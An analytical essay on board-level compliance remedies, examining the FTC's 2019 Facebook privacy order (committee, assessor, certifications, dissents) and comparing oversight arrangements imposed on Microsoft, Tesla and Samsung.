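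The disclaimer matters for powers that appear only in the charter. In 2020 Facebook let the committee investigate any matter within its remit, with full access to the company's books, records, facilities and staff. Part X does not require this power. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025), which governs the committee that now does this work, still lets members hire their own advisers at the company's expense, but it no longer includes the express power to investigate with full access. The board could make that change without the FTC's permission. A committee that depends on the company's goodwill for its investigative powers is in a weak position during a dispute with management, when it would most need them.

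The 2025 charter also lets the full board act in the committee's place on anything outside the committee's sole authority, as far as the law permits. Under the order, however, only a majority of the committee can approve removing a compliance officer or the assessor, for example, so a vote of the full board would not be enough.

### Oversight without a veto

The privacy committee can question management about a product but cannot stop its launch, because the order gives the committee no vote in the privacy review that must come first. Staff decide whether a product passes that review, which the order requires, and for riskier products they must also record which safeguards they rejected and why. The written reports go to the chief executive and the assessor, while the committee hears about material risks in its quarterly briefings.

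The 2020 charter confirmed this division of labour. Management remained responsible for overseeing privacy unless the order, the charter or another law specifically required the committee's approval. The charter also provided that the committee should not duplicate or replace the work of management, the compliance officers or the assessor.

The committee can decide who checks the programme, through its say over the compliance officers and the assessor. If the chief executive wanted to dismiss a compliance officer for blocking a product, a majority of the committee could keep that officer in place. This is useful protection for people who might object to a launch, but it gives their objections no legal effect, so the chief executive could still launch the product.

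Chopra used Facebook's plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram to show the difference between documenting a risk and acting on it. The company would have to record the integration as a potential risk to users and describe how it might reduce that risk, but it would not have to reduce it, get users' consent or obtain the committee's agreement.

A general veto would be hard to run because part-time directors who meet every quarter could not review each change at a company that updates its products continually. Members who approved a launch would also share responsibility for it, and might be less willing to admit later that it had gone wrong. Both objections are weaker against a narrow veto. An order could require the committee's approval for a short list of major decisions, such as merging the data of two large services, and leave everything else to management. It could also let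 the committee delay a launch until the full board had voted. At a company controlled by its founder, the board might well vote as the founder wished, but directors would have to take a recorded position on a specific risk.

### Who has served and what the committee now covers

The committee began as the Privacy Committee in 2020 and later became the Privacy & Product Compliance Committee. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* still disclaimed legal force. In June 2025 Meta merged the committee's work into the Audit & Privacy Committee. Part X permits this by letting the company use an existing committee with an amended charter.

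Nancy Killefer, a former senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey who joined the board in 2020, provides most of the continuity. Fintool's *Nancy Killefer*, a summary of her board service, lists her as chair of the Privacy & Product Compliance Committee in 2024, when it held four meetings, the minimum under the order. Fintool's *Robert Kimmitt* indicates that Kimmitt, a former deputy treasury secretary who is now Meta's lead independent director, also sat on it. Killefer chairs the merged committee. Peggy Alford, the chief financial officer of eBay, and John Arnold, a former energy trader who now co-chairs a philanthropic organisation, took the seats that Tan and Travis left in May 2026.

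Several of these directors have had ties that a stricter definition of independence might have ruled out. Tan runs the chipmaker Broadcom, which Meta paid about $2.3 billion in 2025, while he was on the committee. Kimmitt is senior counsel at a law firm that works for Meta, although he has done no legal work for the company while a director. Alford was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation, from 2017 to 2019. The board judged all three independent. None of these ties shows that a director acted improperly, and Alford's is now several years old. But the order lets other directors judge independence, and it neither lists excluded relationships nor gives the FTC a role in the decision.

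Alford also chairs the nominating committee, whose other members are Elkann, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu. She is therefore one of the four people who decide whether members of the privacy committee are independent and competent, and she sits on that committee herself. Part X does not forbid the overlap.

Besides privacy and the accounts, the merged committee's remit includes tax, transactions with insiders, compliance with European rules on data protection and digital markets, and product areas such as generative AI. In 2024 the separate audit and privacy committees held 19 meetings between them. In 2025 they held nine before the merger, and the new committee held five between June and December. The number of meetings is a crude measure because meetings vary in length, but the same three directors must now divide their time between privacy and many other subjects. To protect the time spent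 on privacy, an order could require a separate committee or set a minimum number of meetings about privacy alone.

### The dissents and the majority's reply

The FTC approved the settlement 3–2, with Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter dissenting. Chopra supported governance changes for repeat offenders in principle, because repeated violations suggest that a company's leaders either approved of lawbreaking or failed to control it. He asked where Facebook's board and audit committee had been while the company broke the 2012 order. But he thought Part X confirmed the existing structure and created a committee with little independence and no meaningful powers.

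Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, took the opposite view. She said the FTC had no legal authority to remove Zuckerberg, but the order "extinguishes his ability unilaterally to chart the path" for handling users' data. She based this on the order's combined requirements, under which staff had to document risks, the chief executive had to certify compliance or risk civil and even criminal penalties, and the assessor could alert both the board and the FTC. The majority's joint statement called these "overlapping channels of compliance", according to Kelley Drye (2019), an American law firm. The firm considered the combination exceptional and the compulsory change to Facebook's certificate a remarkable government intervention in a public company.

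Chopra was too dismissive of the committee's powers, since its control over compliance officers and the assessor can matter a great deal when management wants to silence an objection. His doubts about its independence are better founded. Zuckerberg can replace its members at the next annual meeting, and no clause lets them block a product, so Wilson's word "extinguishes" is too strong. Zuckerberg can still make the decision, but the order makes it harder for him to do so without other people knowing and without leaving a record.

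The commissioners disagreed even more sharply about the business model. Chopra traced the violations to behavioural advertising, which earns more as Facebook learns more about its users. In his view, the order let the company decide how much data to collect as long as it wrote down its reasons. He compared this to making carmakers document the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. He acknowledged that some terms were meaningful, such as those on facial recognition and security phone numbers, but thought them too narrow to constrain the company. Slaughter made a similar argument, and the Los Angeles Times quoted her as "skeptical" that the order would have a meaningful disciplining effect.

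Wilson replied that Congress should write the rules on what data companies may collect and how they may make money from it, and that a case about one company's breach of an order was the wrong place to set them for the whole industry. She recalled that critics in the 1970s had called the FTC the country's second most powerful legislature, and that courts and Congress had rebuked it for going too far. This is a good argument against using an order to regulate an industry, but it is less persuasive against limiting the data practices of a company that the FTC had accused of deceiving users about them. In 2023 the FTC proposed to stop Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, although that proposal led to the litigation over the agency's power to change the order.

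Both dissenters also objected to how the settlement treated individuals. Chopra wrote that he could not find another FTC order against a repeat offender with a release as broad as the one that covered Facebook's officers and directors. He believed that the FTC already had enough evidence to charge Zuckerberg with violating the 2012 order. He added that the certifications could not make up for the release, because they apply only to future conduct. Kelley Drye considered the liability terms unexceptional, but it compared the "neither admits nor denies" wording with the 2012 settlement and did not answer Chopra's point about breadth.

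Slaughter would have sued Facebook and Zuckerberg, according to MIT Technology Review. Noah Phillips, who voted with the majority, told CNN he was "absolutely certain" that the settlement was better than what the FTC might have won in court. Chopra accepted that litigation was uncertain but thought the agency should have investigated further before giving up its claims against individuals. He pointed out that the majority cited no deposition of Zuckerberg or any other Facebook officer or director, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how strong a case against them would have been.

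## Checking what directors are told: certifications, compliance officers and outside assessors

The managers who brief the privacy committee are often the people whose decisions it is supposed to oversee. They can mislead the committee without lying, by calling a risk "under control" when nobody has checked or by leaving it out because it seemed minor.

The Facebook order is meant to solve this by giving the committee a source of information outside management and requiring named people to certify what they report. Part VII covers the privacy programme and its compliance officers, Part VIII the assessor, Part IX the reports on data incidents and Part XI the certifications.

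### One product change, step by step

Suppose that in January a team at Meta wants Instagram to suggest new contacts by using the address books that people have shared with WhatsApp. Meta owns both services, but Chopra noted that the order's review rules expressly cover sharing data with a company that Facebook owns. The change would go through these steps:

1. Before launch, staff review the change for privacy risks and write down what they decided.
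2. If the change poses a material risk, staff also write a privacy review statement. It describes which contact details Instagram would receive and why, how users would find out, whether they would have to consent, what could go wrong, how the team plans to reduce the danger, and which other precautions it decided against. One entry under "what could go wrong" might be that Instagram suggests a woman's new account to a violent former partner.
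3. If management approves, the team launches the feature. It does not have to wait for any of the steps below.
4. The compliance officers summarise the quarter's statements in a report to the chief executive and the assessor. The FTC can ask for a copy.
5. At its next quarterly meeting, perhaps in April, the privacy committee hears from management about material risks.
6. The committee meets the assessor without management in the room. Members can ask whether the review was thorough and whether management's account was accurate.

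The committee could therefore first hear about the feature three months after launch, when Instagram has already used the address books. It would also hear a much shorter version, because a statement of several pages may become a paragraph in the quarterly report and one line in a briefing, all written by company employees.

What the committee hears about a feature depends heavily on how reviewers interpret "material" in step 2. If they decide that the feature is routine, they record that decision but do not have to write a statement, and management has little reason to mention the feature to the committee. The best protection is an assessor who samples features judged routine as well as those judged risky. But a full assessment covers two years of work at a company that changes its products constantly, so the assessor may never have looked at the feature a director asks about.

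### Who picks the people who report, and who can dismiss them

The company chooses its compliance officers, but the privacy committee has power over their approval and removal. This protects the officers' positions but not their resources. Chopra pointed out that the committee has no specific authority over the design, budget or management of the privacy programme. A chief executive who could not dismiss a troublesome compliance officer might still cut that officer's staff.

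Facebook doesn't seem to have understaffed the programme. Protti (2021), in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, wrote that thousands of employees were working on privacy projects. Protti was Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, so this is the company's own account. He also reported that the assessor wanted the privacy organisation to become more effective as an independent compliance function, which depends more on authority than on headcount.

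Accounts differ on who controls the assessor's appointment. The FTC announced in 2019 that it could approve or remove the assessor. Meta (2024) stated, in a filing opposing changes to the order, that only the privacy committee could do either. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, describes an assessor whom the company selects and the FTC approves, and Protti also called the assessor "approved by the FTC". Most likely, the company proposes a name and both the committee and the FTC must accept it.

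The order is less clear about who can remove the assessor. It expressly lets the committee do so, but the FTC's surest way to get rid of a weak assessor may be to withhold its approval before the next assessment. A better-drafted order would state separately who nominates, approves and can dismiss the assessor, and whether any of them can act alone.

The company still pays the assessor, and Chopra warned that outside monitors often lack independence from the companies that pay them. The committee's control over removal helps, because an executive who dislikes a finding cannot simply fire the assessor. But an assessment firm that wants to keep a large client for up to 20 years still has a reason to phrase its findings gently.

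### What the assessor may rely on

Part VIII requires the assessor to determine whether Meta has put in place the ten elements of the privacy programme listed in Part VII, judge how effective each one is, and identify gaps or weaknesses. The elements include yearly risk assessments, yearly tests of safeguards, staff training, controls on outside developers and consultation with independent privacy experts. The first assessment covered about six months, from 25 October 2020 to 22 April 2021, and later ones cover two years each.

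The assessor must base its findings on independent fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and must not rely "primarily" on what management asserts. If a manager in the WhatsApp example told the assessor that Instagram deletes the address books after 30 days, the assessor would need to verify that by checking the age of a sample of stored records.

The word "primarily" still allows an assessor who has tested most of a safeguard to accept management's word for the rest. Some claims are also very hard to test from outside, such as a statement that no other team ever copied the data. The order therefore also prohibits Facebook from misrepresenting anything to the assessor. A manager who misleads the assessor puts the company in breach of an FTC order and exposes it to civil penalties, even if the underlying product would have been lawful.

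A more serious weakness is that the order does not define an effective programme. Chopra complained that the assessor had "no benchmarks for what constitutes effectiveness", and Meta later quoted that complaint in its own defence. Without a benchmark, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same gaps, and directors have no agreed standard for deciding between them. Protti wrote that the first assessment's recommendations were what one would expect for a young and complex programme. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, issued in January 2025, recounts the agency's earlier conclusion that the gaps together presented substantial risks to the public.

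### Incident reports within 30 days

A quarterly cycle is too slow for a data leak, so Part IX sets a separate deadline. Within 30 days of discovering that the data of 500 or more users has been compromised, Facebook must document the incident and its response and send that documentation to the FTC and the assessor.

The FTC's announcement does not name the privacy committee as a recipient of reports on leaks. If Meta discovers a leak the day after a committee meeting, the FTC and the assessor must have the report within a month, but the committee's next regular meeting may be three months away. Management could tell the directors sooner, and at a well-run company it would. An order could remove the doubt by requiring the company to send the committee the same report on the same day.

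The 30 days run from discovery, so the deadline does not apply to a leak the company fails to notice, and a company that looks less hard will find fewer leaks. The assessor's testing is one check on this. The FTC can also demand documents and testimony under the rules that govern federal lawsuits, without first asking a judge for permission.

### What the chief executive signs

Under Part XI, Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify to the FTC every quarter that the company complies with the privacy programme the order requires, and once a year that it complies with the order as a whole. Anyone who signs a false certification risks civil and criminal penalties.

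According to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, the quarterly certifications were to start at the end of 2021, about 20 months after the order took effect. The first assessment was complete by then, so Zuckerberg would have been signing them with a list of known weaknesses already on file.

As Chopra read the certification, the chief executive attests only that the company has followed the required procedures and that he is not aware of any material noncompliance. He does not certify that users' data is safe or that the company collects no more than it needs.

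The order also lets the person signing draw on several sources: personal knowledge, certifications from subordinates (sub-certifications) and summaries that others have prepared. No chief executive could personally check every product at a company of Meta's size, so some such list is unavoidable. But it does limit personal exposure. Imagine that Instagram kept the WhatsApp address books for a year after promising to delete them within 30 days:

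- If the quarterly report described the problem and Zuckerberg still certified compliance, he would be badly exposed. The FTC could get the report and show that he had received it.
- If an engineering manager knew about the problem but signed a clean sub-certification, Zuckerberg could answer that he had relied on it in good faith. The manager would be in more trouble than he was.
- If nobody had noticed, the certification would be wrong but probably not dishonest. Criminal liability for a false statement generally requires proof that the person knew it was false.

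The list therefore protects a chief executive who is honest but badly informed, and does little for one who has read about a problem and signs anyway. This could tempt a chief executive to stay badly informed. The order counters this by requiring the compliance officers to send him the quarterly report. They also sign their own certifications, at their own risk, and he cannot fire them for writing a frank summary. A stricter order could require him to certify that he had read the assessor's latest findings, and to list any the company had not yet fixed.

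Chopra compared these certifications unfavourably with those under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that makes chief executives vouch for their companies' financial reports. Accounting has detailed common standards, so other people can check what an executive certifies. "Complies with the privacy programme" is much vaguer, and so harder to prove false. Chopra also thought the certification would do little to offset an executive's duty to shareholders, which he believed all but required Zuckerberg to maximise data collection. That goes too far, since no duty to shareholders permits an executive to break a binding order.

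The certifications probably have most of their effect inside the company. Before Zuckerberg signs, his lawyers will want written assurances from the people below him, and those people will want the same from their own teams. Someone who would have kept quiet about a doubtful feature now has to sign an assurance about it or object. The objections help the privacy committee only if they reach it, which again depends on management's briefings and the assessor.

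### What the assessments under the 2012 order reported

Facebook already had an outside assessor at the time of the violations that the FTC later alleged. The 2012 order required an independent assessment every two years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), PwC concluded three times that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance".

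The FTC later alleged that for most of those years Facebook let outside apps collect data about users' friends, even when the friends had chosen restrictive settings. In late 2012, about four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a disclosure about this practice from its main privacy page. The sharing continued until at least June 2018. PwC delivered its first assessment in 2013, so all three favourable conclusions came while the sharing was going on.

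Facebook required makers of phones and other devices to go through a certification process before giving them access to profile data. In its 2013 assessment, PwC reported that Facebook had little evidence that it checked what the manufacturers told it, and warned that the lack of monitoring made badly implemented privacy settings harder to detect.

Facebook then replaced the control PwC was testing, which involved validating the manufacturers' compliance, with one that required them to agree to Facebook's data use policy. PwC found no exceptions in the next two assessments. This was presumably accurate, because the manufacturers had agreed to the policy, but the new test did not show whether they were following it.

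Facebook maintained that its arrangements with device makers were lawful because the 2012 order had an exception for service providers. Even if Facebook was right, the episode is good evidence about the assessments. An outsider identified a weakness and told the regulator, and the weakness was then missing from the results without anyone showing that Facebook had fixed it.

Facebook chose the standard it was assessed against and could change it from one assessment to the next. PwC followed professional guidelines that required only a "reasonable basis" for each conclusion, and in practice a written policy was often enough. A congressional staff member told MLex that an assessor might check whether new employees had attended a training session, but not whether they then followed the rules.

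Similarly, PwC reported in 2012 that Google had a comprehensive privacy programme. The FTC took action against the company that year, after The Wall Street Journal revealed that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. David Vladeck, an FTC official when the agency negotiated both orders, told MLex that with hindsight "we probably would write them differently".

The 2019 order answers several of these failures directly:

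| Problem under the 2012 order | Clause in the 2019 order | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook chose the standard and could change it | The assessor tests ten elements that the order lists | No benchmark for "effective" |
| A written policy could count as evidence | Independent fact-gathering, sampling and testing | Some reliance on management's word |
| A weakness could vanish from the next report | Management must bring the committee plans for fixing material issues, including unresolved ones from earlier assessments | No general deadline for a fix |
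| An assessment came only every two years | The assessor meets the committee every quarter, with time away from management | Directors have to ask good questions |

The third row matters most for the device-maker problem. If the 2019 order had applied in 2013, PwC's warning would have gone to a committee of directors, and management would have had to bring the committee a plan. Facebook might still have proposed replacing the control with a weaker one, but it would have had to defend the change to directors who could then ask PwC in private whether the new control solved the problem.

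### Giving the assessor's findings more force

Like the privacy committee, the assessor cannot stop a launch. In 2023 the FTC proposed a change that would have barred Meta from introducing any new or modified product, service or feature while the assessor's latest report showed a material gap. The freeze would have lasted until the assessor confirmed in writing that Meta had fixed everything.

Meta objected that this would turn the assessor into a manager. Unlike an assessor, directors and executives owe duties to the company when they decide what to launch. Meta also argued that the freeze was far too broad. A weakness that affected only Instagram could have blocked an improvement to WhatsApp, and on a literal reading Meta could not have enlarged a font.

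Meta's most interesting objection concerned incentives. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, argued in an expert report for the company that a good compliance programme always finds gaps, and that an assessor who never found any should arouse suspicion. If each gap can halt product launches, employees have a strong reason to hide problems, and the company has a reason to prefer small, safe changes to its programme over ambitious ones.

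The objection that the rule is too broad is convincing. The argument about incentives has merit too, but it applies to some extent to any penalty for bad findings, and the ban on misleading the assessor is meant to discourage hiding problems. A narrower rule would address much of Meta's case. It could delay only the product with the gap, define "material" in advance, and let the privacy committee lift the delay by a recorded vote. The decision would then stay with directors, who do owe duties to the company.

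### The auditor in the 2026 settlement with the states

In August 2026, Meta settled with state attorneys general over harm to children. Under the settlement, Meta and the states jointly choose an outside auditor, who has access to raw data and Meta's staff and reports directly to a committee of at most six attorney general offices. Most of the auditor's recommendations do not bind Meta, and the auditor's reports are confidential.

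None of the announced terms concerns Meta's board, so they neither require the auditor to report to the directors nor give a board committee a say in appointing or removing the auditor.

| | Assessor under the Facebook order | Auditor under the 2026 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Company proposes; privacy committee and FTC approve | Meta and the states choose jointly |
| Evidence | Own fact-gathering, sampling and testing | Raw data and access to staff |
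| Who receives the findings | FTC, Justice Department and privacy committee | Up to six attorney general offices |
| Force of the findings | Management must give the committee plans to fix material issues | Recommendations are mostly non-binding |
| Requirement to inform directors | Quarterly meeting | None announced |

Joint selection looks like the better way to get an independent auditor, because the company does not control the list of candidates. Access to raw data also helps, because the auditor could use it to measure compliance with some of the settlement's terms, such as the default daily time limit for teenagers. With usage logs, the auditor could count how many teenagers' accounts on the default setting exceeded the limit. An assessor judging whether a privacy programme is "effective" has no comparable figure to check.

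But the attorneys general could learn about a serious problem at Meta long before its directors do. Suppose the auditor finds that the overnight block fails on older phones and recommends a repair. Because the recommendation is non-binding, Meta's managers could decline it without telling the board. Meta would still have a reason to fix the failure, since the states could go to court if it breached the settlement. The directors would play no part unless they asked management the right question or management chose to tell them.

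Under both arrangements, employees may speak more freely to an outsider whose report will stay private, and the raw data may include trade secrets or information about children, but confidentiality leaves the public with very little information. The FTC's published decision redacts even the number of gaps in Facebook's first assessment, so outsiders have had to rely heavily on Protti's summary for a general description.

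Where the report goes also affects what shareholders can find out later. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect board minutes and the materials directors received. If an assessor's warning reached the privacy committee, shareholders may be able to get the records and argue that the directors ignored it. A warning that went only to the attorneys general would not appear in those records.

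## Changing the chair or adding outside oversight: Microsoft, Tesla and Samsung

Microsoft, Tesla and Samsung also came under new supervision because of legal trouble, but none got a committee quite like Facebook's. Directors at each company would have found it hard to overrule its leader, so the three cases help show whether a design other than Facebook's would have constrained such a leader better.

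### Microsoft: outside directors and outside engineers

In 2000 a federal judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. An appeals court threw out the break-up in June 2001 but upheld the core finding, and the Justice Department settled that November. On 1 November 2002 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved most of that settlement and issued a separate judgment for the nine states and the District of Columbia that had held out. The separate judgment's competition rules largely matched the settlement's, but its compliance arrangements differed.

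The states' judgment gave Microsoft 30 days to form a compliance committee of at least three directors, none of them a present or former employee. The committee had to hire a compliance officer, who reported both to it and to the chief executive. The chief executive could dismiss the officer only if the committee agreed. The officer had to:

- give the judgment to directors, officers and the employees it affected, and brief them on it every year;
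- collect their signed statements that they had read it and knew that a breach could put them in contempt of court;
- keep a record of complaints and of what Microsoft did about them;
- certify compliance to the states each year, and promptly report any credible evidence of a violation.

The duty to report violations is the most valuable item on that list, because the officer could alert the states without permission from the chief executive or the directors.

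The test for committee members was crude but easy to check, because anyone can find out whether a director has worked for Microsoft. The Facebook order's test of independence depends on other directors' opinions. But a supplier or an old friend of Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, could have passed the Microsoft test. The judgment also did not protect members from losing their seats.

Kollar-Kotelly refused the states' request for a special master, an outsider with powers to investigate complaints. Instead, she wrote that she would hold Microsoft's directors "responsible for implementing each provision of this remedial decree". She added Machiavelli's remark that a prince never lacks legitimate reasons to break a promise.

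Under the federal settlement, Microsoft and the government each picked one outside software expert, and those two picked a third. This technical committee could hire staff, read Microsoft's source code and interview its employees, but nobody could use its findings as evidence in court.

The technical committee's engineers seem to have found more than the directors did. Microsoft had to license the protocols that let competitors' server software work with Windows, and the licences were of little use without accurate documentation. The engineers tested the documentation and found hundreds of errors and gaps, and in 2006 Microsoft agreed to redo much of it. The three part-time directors could hardly have done this testing themselves, and there is no public sign that they spotted the problem first, though they may have pressed management in private.

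An episode in 2005 is more direct evidence against the compliance programme. Microsoft sent makers of portable music players a draft agreement that would have stopped them from distributing competitors' media software alongside Microsoft's. Three years of briefings and signed statements had not prevented the draft, but Microsoft withdrew it quickly after one of the makers complained. Its lawyer blamed a junior employee who had not understood the company's obligations. Kollar-Kotelly said the episode might point to a weakness in Microsoft's compliance process.

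### How five years became eight and a half

The judgment was due to expire in November 2007, but the delay over the documentation led to extensions. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to extend the protocol terms by two years. A group of states then asked, without the Justice Department's support, for the remaining terms to run until 2012. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended them to November 2009. She said this was not a punishment, and reasoned that the terms were meant to work together and could not do so while the documentation was incomplete. In 2009 Microsoft agreed to a further extension, and oversight ended on 12 May 2011.

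The states were therefore useful as a second enforcer. If the Justice Department alone had controlled the case, most of the judgment would probably have expired on schedule.

Microsoft later broke a promise to the European Commission to show European Windows users a screen for choosing a web browser. From May 2011 to July 2012, about 15 million users did not see the screen, and the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. American oversight ended in the same month that the failure began, but the timing is weak evidence on whether the two were connected. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and the compliance committee's job under the judgment was to oversee the American terms, not the European promise.

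### Tesla: a new chair and an approval rule

On 7 August 2018 Elon Musk tweeted that he could take Tesla private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. According to the SEC (2018), he had not discussed a price with any potential backer, and the tweets pushed Tesla's shares up by more than 6%. The agency charged Tesla separately because the company had told investors in 2013 to look to Musk's Twitter account for important news but had no process for checking what he posted there.

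The settlements barred Musk from the chair for three years and required two additional independent directors, an independent chair, a new committee of independent directors and controls on Musk's communications. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, to be distributed to harmed investors, without admitting or denying the allegations.

The controls required Tesla to approve in advance any written statement by Musk that contained, or reasonably could contain, information material to shareholders, so someone at the company could block it. Tesla also had to employ or designate an experienced securities lawyer, and the SEC's staff could reject one whose qualifications they found unacceptable. Musk signed his own agreement to follow Tesla's procedures, so he could personally be held in contempt for a breach.

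Musk stayed on as chief executive. In *Statement Regarding Agreed Settlements With Elon Musk and Tesla*, the SEC's chairman, Clayton, explained such compromises in general terms, saying that ordinary shareholders can suffer when a company loses someone whose skills it needs. The concern is sensible, but it meant the new chair and committee had to supervise a man whom the regulator had treated as hard to replace.

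Tesla appointed Robyn Denholm, a director since 2014, as chair. One of the two new directors was Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, who had publicly called himself a close friend of Musk two months earlier. Such a friendship did not disqualify him, but an order could let the regulator object to new directors, as the SEC could object to Tesla's lawyer.

In December 2018 Musk told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that nobody was reviewing his tweets before he posted them. He also said it was unrealistic to expect Denholm to oversee him, because as the largest shareholder he could call a vote and "get anything done that I want". This was an exaggeration, since Clayton put Musk's stake at about 22% and Tesla had no shares with extra votes. If all shareholders voted, Musk would have needed about 36% of the remaining shares for a majority ((0.50 − 0.22)/0.78). But a popular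 chief executive can often get that much support, and directors who expect him to get it have little reason to challenge him.

### The contempt motion of 2019

On 19 February 2019 Musk tweeted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. About four hours later he corrected himself, saying he had meant the annual rate of production by the end of the year and that Tesla still expected to deliver about 400,000 cars. Nobody had approved the first tweet. Six days later the SEC asked Judge Alison Nathan, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, to hold him in contempt.

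Musk argued that the tweet was not material because it repeated public information, and that Tesla's policy let him decide this himself. The SEC replied that he had not sought approval for any tweet about Tesla since the policy took effect in December. The original wording had left room for Musk to claim that he could decide which tweets needed approval, which would make the power to approve them very weak.

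Nathan did not rule on contempt. In April she told the two sides to negotiate, and they agreed to replace the general test with a list of subjects that always needed the lawyer's approval. These included:

- Tesla's financial condition and results;
- proposed mergers, acquisitions and joint ventures;
- production, sales and delivery figures that Tesla had not already published;
- new lines of business unrelated to its existing ones;
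- Musk's own purchases and sales of Tesla shares.

A majority of the independent directors could add to the list. Musk paid no fine over the February tweet.

The list was clearly better drafted, since a tweet about production figures is much easier to identify than one that "reasonably could" be material, but it did not settle every case. In July 2019 Musk tweeted without approval that he hoped Tesla would make about 1,000 solar roofs a week by the end of the year. In May 2020 he tweeted, again without approval, that Tesla's share price was too high in his opinion. The SEC's staff considered both tweets violations. Tesla answered that neither needed approval because the first was an aspiration and the second a personal opinion.

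In a 2020 letter, the SEC's staff accused Tesla of having "abdicated" its duties under the court's order, but the agency did not go to court over either tweet. Tesla's reading of the solar tweet is especially hard to accept, because a production target is a production figure even if it is only aspirational. By then, the people responsible for restraining Musk were telling the SEC why this was unnecessary.

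### The attempts to end the decree

In November 2021 Musk asked his Twitter followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, and the share price fell by nearly 5% on the next trading day. The SEC demanded documents about whether he had obtained approval for the tweet. Musk responded in March 2022 by asking the court to end the settlement. He said that he had signed it under financial pressure, because a long fight with the SEC could have ruined Tesla, and that the approval rule violated his right to free speech. He also accused the SEC of using the settlement to harass him.

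In April 2022 Judge Lewis Liman, who had taken over the case, refused to release Musk from the settlement. An appeals court upheld his decision in May 2023. It found no evidence that the SEC had harassed Musk, and held that people may give up some of their speech rights in a settlement. It also said that Musk could have fought the original case, and that changing his mind later was not a reason to release him. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in April 2024.

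The free-speech argument was not frivolous, since a government agency would ordinarily struggle to require someone to get a lawyer's approval before publishing statements. By settling, the SEC obtained a remedy it might not have won at trial. Investors who sued over the same 2018 tweets lost before a jury in 2023, although they had to prove things the SEC would not have needed to prove, such as their own losses.

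The decree survived every legal challenge, but there is little evidence that Tesla's directors used it to control Musk. Every public attempt to enforce it came from the SEC. The lawyer may have quietly stopped some tweets, but nobody outside the company can count them. The change of chair outlasted the three-year bar but did not obviously weaken Musk. Denholm was still chair in November 2025, when shareholders approved a pay award to him worth up to about $1 trillion, which she had campaigned for.

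A Delaware judge was harsher about the board. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick cancelled Musk's 2018 pay award after finding that he had controlled the process that led to it. She also called Denholm's approach to oversight "lackadaisical". The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025. The case concerned pay, not tweets, but McCormick's account of deferential directors fits what happened to the approval rule.

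### Samsung: a committee outside the board

Lee Jae-yong, the head of Samsung's founding family, went on trial in 2017 for bribing South Korea's president, Park Geun-hye, through a confidante. He wanted government support for his succession to control of the group. A court sentenced him to five years in prison, an appeals court reduced and suspended the sentence, and in August 2019 the Supreme Court sent the case back for a retrial.

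At the first hearing of the retrial, in October 2019, Judge Jung Joon-young of the Seoul High Court said Samsung needed a compliance programme that could stop wrongdoing by its top executives. Neither side had raised the issue. He cited American sentencing guidelines, which allow a lighter punishment for a company with an effective compliance programme, and later indicated that he might take such a programme into account when sentencing Lee. The prosecutors tried unsuccessfully to have him removed from the case for bias.

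Samsung recruited Kim Ji-hyung, a former Supreme Court justice, to lead a new compliance committee with six outside members and one Samsung executive. The committee started work on 5 February 2020. Seven Samsung companies, including Samsung Electronics, signed agreements with it. Samsung E&A, an engineering company, became the eighth after its board voted to join in January 2026, according to 서 (2026), in *이찬희 삼성 준감위원장 연임...삼성E&A 합류*. A company that joined by a vote of its own board could presumably leave the same way.

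Putting the committee outside the board made sense because the family's control of Samsung ran through several companies. In 2020 Lee owned less than 1% of Samsung Electronics, and his influence came mainly through a stake of about 17% in another group company, Samsung C&T, and through shareholdings between the companies. A committee of one company's directors would have seen only part of this structure, while a committee with agreements across the group could follow a transaction from one company to the next.

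The committee reviews companies' plans and makes recommendations. Its current chair, the lawyer Lee Chan-hee, described the process in a July 2026 interview reported in *삼성 준감위장 "정책·기업 운영은 국민 바라보고 해야"* (황, 2026). A company sends the committee any plan within its remit before the plan reaches the board's agenda. The committee checks that the plan and the steps behind it are lawful, but does not judge whether the plan is good business. If a company rejects a recommendation, the committee can publish the rejection but cannot block the plan.

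Samsung's committee has the advantage of early review. It can comment before directors decide, whereas Facebook's privacy committee may first hear of a product after its launch. However, Samsung's committee depends on the companies to send it the right plans.

The committee also won concessions that a court might have found difficult to order. In March 2020 it recommended that Lee apologise for misconduct connected with his succession and for the group's hostility to trade unions. He apologised on television in May and promised to end the no-union policy and not to pass control to his children. He was still awaiting sentence, so he had an obvious reason to cooperate.

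### Why the Seoul court gave it little weight

Jung asked three experts to evaluate the committee, one chosen by the court and the others by the prosecution and the defence. They disagreed. On 18 January 2021 the court sentenced Lee to two and a half years in prison. It accepted that he was sincere about compliance but found that the new system did not meet its standard of effectiveness, so the court would not count it in his favour. It gave three main reasons:

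1. The committee dealt with the kinds of misconduct Samsung already knew about. It had not shown that it could identify and prevent new kinds.
2. Samsung had no specific plan for monitoring the office that coordinated the group. Lee's instructions could pass through that office without the committee's seeing them.
3. The system did not cover misconduct at Samsung companies that had not signed an agreement.

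The second reason is the most persuasive. The bribery had involved the group's central leadership, so a system that monitored the individual companies but not that leadership did not cover the most likely source of further bribery. The first reason is harsher, because the committee was less than a year old and nobody can prove that a new body will catch an unfamiliar crime.

Lee went to prison as a result of the ruling. The court could have suspended his sentence, since South Korean law allows this for sentences of up to three years. The government released him on parole that August and pardoned him a year later.

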